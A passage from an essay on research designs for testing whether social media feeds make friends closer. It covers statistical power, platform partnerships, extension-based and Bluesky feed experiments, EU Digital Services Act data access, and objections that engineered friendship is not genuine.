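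It may be better to study the people whom the feed helps most. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1 per cent may be a 10 per cent change for a tenth of users. Suppose an average effect of 0.03 came entirely from a rise in closeness of 0.3 among the tenth of users who had recently moved to a new town. A study of those people alone would need only about 175 in each group. The researchers would have to choose the subgroup in advance, because if they search enough subgroups afterwards, one will probably show an effect by chance.

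### Who could run it

Only a large platform could run the full design. The feeds without a revenue floor would cost it money, but Meta has accepted such losses before. In 2020 it gave some users a semi-chronological feed for research with academics. Cunningham and colleagues report that time spent fell by an average of 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months. But Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that such partnerships are rare and highly selective. Outside researchers would also need a contract that let them publish results embarrassing to the platform.

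Researchers can use a browser extension to rerank a feed without the company's help. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reranked the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. They used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and changed how many of these posts people saw. A similar extension could test a proxy for closeness, but as *Paper Skygest* (2026) explains, extensions can often only reorder what the platform has already sent, so they couldn't move up a sister's post that X never sent.

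Recruitment is also hard. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, only 9,386 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. At that rate, the study would need about 870,000 installs to get 480,000 participants.

Researchers have more control on open networks such as Bluesky, where they can build feeds for users to choose and decide which posts appear and in what order. In an experiment by William Brady and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026, 2,000 Americans on Bluesky each used one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed the newest first, and the third gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts.

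Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement feed contained nearly 80 per cent more moral outrage than the chronological feed after the election. People with the less toxic feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed. This is some evidence that a feed can be less hostile without being less enjoyable, but the outcomes the university reports don't include closeness between friends. The researchers planned the study to detect effects of 0.20, according to a summary of the paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. The study could therefore have missed the small effects a feed is likely to have on closeness.

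*A Parallel-World Experiment on Ranking Rules, Quality Allocation, Concentration, and Path Dependence* (Gaffney and colleagues, 2026) is a registered plan for another Bluesky experiment, which was due to run from 23 June to 23 September 2026. It would divide about 9,000 users of a news feed among three ranking rules. Each rule would run in three separate copies, so likes in one copy would affect the ranking only there. The researchers would judge posts mainly by how people respond to them in a different, chronological feed. Those responses work much like a held-out measure because the rankings under test influence them less. The registration includes no results.

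Researchers studying closeness could borrow both ideas, but Bluesky would suit them less well than Facebook. Many people's relatives aren't on Bluesky, and researchers who run their own feed have no advertising income to protect. They could set an artificial limit on lost time, but this wouldn't show how executives behave when real money is at stake. Even with 9,000 people split between only two feeds, a study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.06 or larger.

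European law gives researchers a way to examine experiments that companies have already run. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study "systemic risks", which include serious harm to mental well-being. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (European Commission, 2025) lists A/B test results as an example of data they can request. A/B tests compare versions of a product on different users. The regulation adds that commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing a request.

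Such data could help test the revenue explanation. If a company repeatedly found that a change brought friends closer but rejected it because visits fell, that would be strong evidence that the company put revenue first. Researchers would still need to know why executives made each decision, and they couldn't use this route to make a company run a new experiment.

The route has produced no data so far. According to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), researchers could expect the first decisions in late February 2026. But in a conference talk on 16 September 2026, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said that regulators had not yet approved any application for non-public data (reported in Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

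Researchers have a separate route to public data, but using it has also been difficult. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access. In July it accepted X's plan to improve, and X has six months to carry it out before an independent audit, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. Samuel (2026) writes in *X's Data Access Remedies* that none of the applications to X in one public tracker had led to direct access. Better access to public posts would help researchers study publishers, but they would learn little about friendships that people mostly conduct in private.

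### What no experiment can settle

Suppose the full study works. Ruth had lost touch with Imran, a former colleague, until her feed showed her his post about his wife's illness. A year later they both say they are close, and Ruth drives him to the hospital every Thursday. A critic might still say that this isn't genuine closeness, because engineers arranged it.

If the critic defines genuine closeness as closeness that nobody arranged, no evidence, including the Thursday drives, can count against the claim, because the claim is then about what a word means. The definition also awkwardly excludes friendships that began when a host seated two people together at dinner.

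The critic could make a testable claim by predicting how engineered friendships will differ from other friendships. Pettit's account of friendship, for example, suggests that they will be more likely to lapse when they become inconvenient, such as when one friend moves away.

Researchers can test this without knowing which friendships the feed produced. Take 1,000 pairs from each group in which one person moves away after everyone has returned to the ordinary feed, again with invented numbers:

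| Group | Close before the move | Still close if the extra friendships last as well as others | Still close if none of the extra friendships last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feed | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Connection feed | 450 | 338 | 300 |

A result near 300 would support the critic's prediction, and a result near 338 would count against it. The researchers would need about 2,400 such pairs from each group to tell the two results apart reliably. They would also have to assume that the feed didn't weaken the 400 friendships that would have existed without it.

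The critic might instead predict that engineered friendships suffer when people learn how they came about. At the end of the study, the researchers could tell a random half of the pairs what the feed had been for, ask everyone about closeness a month later, and then tell the rest. If Ruth and Imran laugh about it and she still drives him on Thursday, and most other pairs react similarly, the prediction is wrong. The critic could then return to the original definition, but would have to give up the claim that engineered friendships are more fragile.

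Experiments also can't determine what a gain in closeness is worth. A feed might lead a woman to ring her sister more often and miss two choir rehearsals a month. Researchers can measure both changes, but she and her sister may reasonably disagree about whether she is better off.
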